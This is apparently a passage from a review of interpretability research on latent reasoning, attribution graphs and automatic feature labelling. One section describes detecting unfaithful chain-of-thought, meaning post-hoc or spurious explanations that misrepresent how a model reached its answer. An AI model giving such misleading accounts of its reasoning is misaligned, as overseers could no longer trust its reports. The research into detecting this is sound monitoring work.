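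Even if researchers identified the algorithm, the networks that use it would still differ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the matrices a network uses vary with the random seed, and that researchers can find out which ones it uses only after training.

### Matched controls for latent reasoning

Latent-reasoning models are designed to reason in several steps without writing them out. At each step, the model feeds an activation back in as its next input instead of producing a word. Researchers have reported seeing search and step-by-step arithmetic in these activations. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) checked whether the same patterns appear in models without the mechanism that supposedly causes them.

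The models were versions of GPT-2 trained with two latent-reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI. The main control used the same training curriculum as Coconut but replaced the fed-back activations with fixed placeholder tokens. Another control kept Coconut's feedback but changed the curriculum.

The evidence for search came from a task that requires following links through a graph. Coconut first spreads probability over several possible next nodes, then concentrates it on those that lead to the target. Earlier researchers interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time. The placeholder model showed the same pattern without any feedback, while the model with the altered curriculum showed the reverse, so the pattern depends on the curriculum.

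In arithmetic, the logit lens showed intermediate results in CODI's latent steps, as if the model were using a scratchpad. It showed them even more often in the placeholder model, which was much less accurate. In every model, the latent steps followed the order of the written solution much less closely at later steps.

Aswal and colleagues also removed the latent steps, or the placeholders, at test time. The table gives accuracy with and without them, in that order:

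| Model | Graph task | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Placeholder control | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

Coconut relied heavily on its latent steps for arithmetic but hardly needed them for the graph task, where the apparent search was found. However, a model may still use latent steps it doesn't need. On the graph task, amplifying the most influential directions in Coconut's latent steps changed its answers far more often than amplifying random directions did.

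The controls rule out only the claim that feedback is responsible for the pattern. Coconut could still be searching, and so could the placeholder model, using its extra positions as larger models used rows of dots. The models tested here are small and have only six latent steps, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Narrowing the candidates

An intervention is most useful when the remaining explanations predict different outcomes for it, as with the swap that distinguishes the two readings of P and Q.

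New inputs should differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the explanation. The maps that failed on unfamiliar names had passed on new sentences with familiar names. Geiger and colleagues cite a more encouraging result by Huang and others, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. For example, if a model has a general method for checking whether a price lies between two numbers, that method should also work when the price is in Turkish lira.

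An untrained network is a useful control for the map itself. If an algorithm scores as well on random weights as on trained ones, its score is not evidence of what the network learned. A control with the same training but without the proposed mechanism, like the placeholder model, instead tests whether that mechanism produces the pattern.

Limiting the map's complexity excludes the most contrived explanations, but nobody has a principled way to set the limit. Linear maps are a reasonable default because later layers can easily use information in that form. But they can miss real structure, since some small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues intuitively favour linear maps in the sentence-completion experiment, but say they cannot justify the preference formally. Reporting scores at several levels of complexity would at least show how much the conclusions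 depend on the limit chosen.

Some alternative explanations will survive all of this, but not all of them matter. Two formulas that differ only in their labels describe the same computation. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. However, an explanation based on a stored answer makes different predictions from one based on a computed carry.

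## Using attribution graphs to judge reasoning at scale

A single attribution graph may be only one of several explanations that fit, and the transcoder used to build it may have left out steps, but thousands of graphs together could still be useful. If a transcoder distorts the model's computation in much the same way on every prompt, graphs of correct and incorrect reasoning can differ consistently even though neither shows exactly what the model did. Researchers have tried to use these differences to find mistakes and misleading explanations. They have also begun to automate graph labelling, which can take a person an hour or two per graph.

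### Finding wrong steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for every step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote while solving Boolean expressions (True and False joined by "and", "or" and "not"), arithmetic expressions, and school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct. For the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, a program also checked whether the expression remaining after each step still had the right value, and the researchers kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear how to classify a step that calculates correctly from a wrong number.

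The method uses per-layer transcoders and reduces each graph to a list of measurements. Some measurements describe the graph as a whole, such as the number of active features and the model's confidence in the next token. Others record how active and influential the features are and which layers they are in. The rest describe how the arrows are arranged, such as how densely they connect the nodes and the length of the shortest path from input to output. None of the measurements records what a feature represents.

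A classifier then learned to predict from these numbers whether a step was wrong. The table shows how often the classifier gave a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong step than to a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
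| Word problems | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but the signs of an error differ between tasks. A classifier trained on word problems did slightly worse than chance when tested on Boolean expressions, so anyone checking a new kind of reasoning would need labelled examples of it.

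Even the best-performing classifier is far from a practical error detector because errors are rare, making up only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps. At a setting that catches 95% of errors, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms. On word problems, it would flag 80% of the correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool, since building a graph for every step also takes far more computation than the alternatives.

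The comparison with other methods somewhat favours the graphs. The best alternatives were simple scores calculated from the model's output, with no training on labelled errors. Two trained probes did little better than guessing, but their input was an average of the activations over the whole step, and on two of the three tasks the layer selected for them was the embedding layer, which comes before any of the model's computation. A better probe might narrow the gap.

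### Predicting an error and explaining it

The classifier's arithmetic score fell from 92.5% to 90.9% when Zhao and colleagues left out the measurements of the arrangement of the graph's arrows, and to 88.3% when they left out the measurements of activation and influence. The classifier therefore depended least on this arrangement, which is the part of the graph that could most resemble a procedure.

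The timing of the measurements also matters. Zhao and colleagues built each graph at the last token of a step, after the model had already written any mistake, so the graph traces the choice of the next token. With graphs from the end of the previous step, the arithmetic score was 86%. They suggest that the signs of a flawed computation are most complete once the step is finished. Some of the signal could also come from the model's reaction to a mistake it has just written. Neither graph covers the token at which the model writes the result of a calculation.

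Predicting errors doesn't require knowing which of these is right. A classifier could learn that mistakes are common when influence is spread across many weakly active features. That pattern could be reliable without revealing whether the model had dropped a carry or parsed a bracket incorrectly.

In two cases, the researchers traced an error to a particular feature. Given (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14, ignoring the outer bracket. The graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, the model turned −(5 + (4 × 9)) into −1 − 41 = −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature led it to write −1 × 41 = −41.

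These interventions show that the features affect what the model writes, but they explain less about why it went wrong. The feature in the first case was in the last layer, where it can affect only the scores for the next token, so suppressing it just made the model less likely to write about multiplying. The reason the model preferred to multiply must lie earlier in the computation. Two successful corrections are also too few to show how often the method would work.

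### Comparing written steps with internal graphs

A written step can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect this by comparing the model's explanation with its attribution graphs. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works as follows:

1. In each sentence of the reasoning, it selects a few tokens at which the model was uncertain and which, if replaced, would change the rest of the sentence or the model's later predictions.
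2. It traces a small attribution graph for those tokens and condenses it into a vector.
3. It produces another vector for the same sentence by averaging the model's activations at layer 15.
4. It links the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector, and measures how poorly the networks match. A large mismatch counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The researchers tested it on reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, covering logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. It was 69% to 78% accurate, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text alone. Tracing only selected tokens meant it used about half as much memory as Zhao and colleagues' method, which ran out of memory on two of the four test sets.

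The score probably does not measure a mismatch between text and computation. The vectors that represent the text are themselves activations, so the method compares two summaries of the model's internal state. Training also makes the two networks' outputs more similar for reasoning that people labelled faithful and less similar for reasoning they labelled unfaithful, so it is designed to produce a large mismatch on unfaithful reasoning. None of the reported ablations removes the attribution graphs entirely, so it is unclear whether the graphs add anything beyond the layer-15 activations.

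The labels also limit what the detector can learn, because people assigned them by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 looked correct, and only an examination of the model's internals suggested otherwise. An annotator would probably have labelled that explanation faithful, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to classify similar explanations the same way.

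The labels distinguish post-hoc reasoning, written to justify an answer already chosen, from spurious chains, whose steps read well but do not connect the question to the answer. Post-hoc reasoning correlated mainly with mismatches between individual sentences (0.58, against 0.22 for mismatches in the links between sentences), while spurious chains correlated mainly with mismatches in the links (0.61, against 0.24 for individual sentences). This difference is harder to attribute to the training, because the objective treated both kinds simply as unfaithful and so did not directly teach it. Still, the two kinds of text may differ in simpler ways, such as length.

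### Whether a deeper graph means more reasoning

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, interpreted the shape of the graph more directly. They gave Llama-3 8B Instruct retrieved passages and questions that require several facts, and had it write out its reasoning. For each of three question sets, they compared the graphs of 500 correct answers with those of 500 incorrect ones. They measured depth as the number of arrows in the longest directed path, and they take greater depth to suggest "more compositional reasoning". Graphs of correct answers were deeper and denser, with influence spread more evenly over the nodes.

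A longer explanation could produce the same result. Guo and colleagues describe merging the features at each token, so the arrows run from token to token. If every token influenced the next, a 40-token explanation would contain a path of 39 arrows and an 80-token explanation would contain a path of 79, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Comparing equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers does not make the explanations equal in length.

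Length is probably not the whole explanation, because larger graphs tend to be less dense and these were denser. But density itself increases depth, since an extra arrow can lengthen the longest path and can never shorten it. Suppose A, B and C each have a single arrow, to D, so the longest path is 1. Adding arrows from A to B and from B to C makes it 3. Depth and density are therefore not independent signs of better reasoning. The depth measure also ignores the strength of the arrows, so a chain of very weak influences counts for more than one strong direct link.

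Merging the features at each token can also hide real steps. When DeepSeek V3 solved an equation without filler, its intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the same position. Merging would reduce that whole chain to a single node. If the features are kept separate, a signal that is merely repeated from layer to layer adds depth without adding a reasoning step, as in the chain of seven Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues found. Cross-layer transcoders can shorten such chains or remove real steps, so a graph's depth depends partly on the tool used to build it.

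A shallow graph is not necessarily a sign of poor reasoning either. A network that works out all the carries in parallel can add numbers of any length in few sequential steps. A better test of depth would use explanations of equal length for questions known to require one, two or three facts, and measure whether depth rises with the number of facts. Researchers could then interrupt the longest path inside the model to see whether the answer depends on it.

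Like Zhao and colleagues' measurements, these graph measurements can be useful whether or not the interpretation is correct. A classifier trained on the graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate at identifying correct answers than the model was when asked to judge its own answer. Guo and colleagues also adjusted attention so that the early layers focused more on the question and less on the retrieved text, while the later layers kept using the question. On 667 questions with distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This supports their view that some errors come from neglecting the question, but it doesn't test what depth means.

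### Automatic labels for addition

Measurements of a graph's shape leave out what its nodes represent, and labelling thousands of graphs by hand is impractical. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature in Gemma-2-2B, based on five texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes, then sort the descriptions into groups. Labelling a graph cost between a few cents and about 60 cents. The system found a group for the bridge entity in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less probable and amplifying them made it more probable, including on questions Gemma had got wrong.

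Addition went much worse. On about 200 sums, the system produced 1,885 groups, but only 12 were named for an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named for a visible token, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and another 29% just promoted numbers. One group in the graph for 60 + 90 was called "year digits".

Yet the groups scored well on a standard test. Given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, a language model picked out the one that belonged to the group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation. A group of features for the digit 4, for example, is coherent whether or not it helps explain the computation. The test also favours this method because the method forms its groups from the same kind of description. On 15 other graphs,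 its groups scored 93%, compared with 67% for groups made by people.

*ADAG*, a system by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), starts from what a neuron does on the task. For each neuron in a graph, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. It compares two neurons by the formula

S = 2ac / (a + c)

where a is the similarity of their inputs and c the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to 0. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, S is only 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same tokens but favour different answers therefore tend to end up in different clusters. Language models then write the labels.

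Arora and colleagues ran this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and formed 256 clusters. Many matched the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues had described. One was active for even sums, and another, labelled "sums near 42", was active for sums near 40 and near 140. Sums that differ by 100 share a position on a circle with a period of 100, like the one in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix.

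The difference in evidence probably explains much of the contrast. Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in astronomical tables and journal citations. Someone who saw five such texts might well call it a feature for dates or references, but its role in addition would be easier to see across thousands of sums. The models also differ. Gemma writes its answers digit by digit, and the graph for 114 + 405 explains only the first digit, 5. Finding that digit doesn't require an exact last digit, so a lookup feature for the last digits may not have been part of the graph.

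ADAG's labels are still an uncertain guide to what the clusters do. For 18 + 24, Arora and colleagues switched off each cluster in the graph and then doubled it, and no single change altered the top answer, 42. Switching off a cluster for even operands made the model give some probability to 41 and 43, as the label would predict. But switching off "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 94%, about the same as after most of the other changes. Switching off a cluster labelled "first operand 86", a number that isn't in the problem, lowered it to 82%. Single clusters might have weak effects because many heuristics contribute to one answer, or because the clusters contribute nothing. Switching off several related clusters together would help to distinguish these explanations.

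On the Dallas question, single clusters had large effects. Switching off a cluster for capital cities changed the answer from Austin to Texas. Switching off another, labelled "Dallas Texas", reduced the probability of Austin from 96.5% to 52.7%. However, an earlier manual analysis of the same model had put Dallas and Texas in separate groups. ADAG's formula tends to merge them because the prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the Texas neurons get their activation largely from "Dallas", and both kinds of neuron favour "Austin". With the city and the state in one cluster, the graph cannot show the step from Dallas to Texas.
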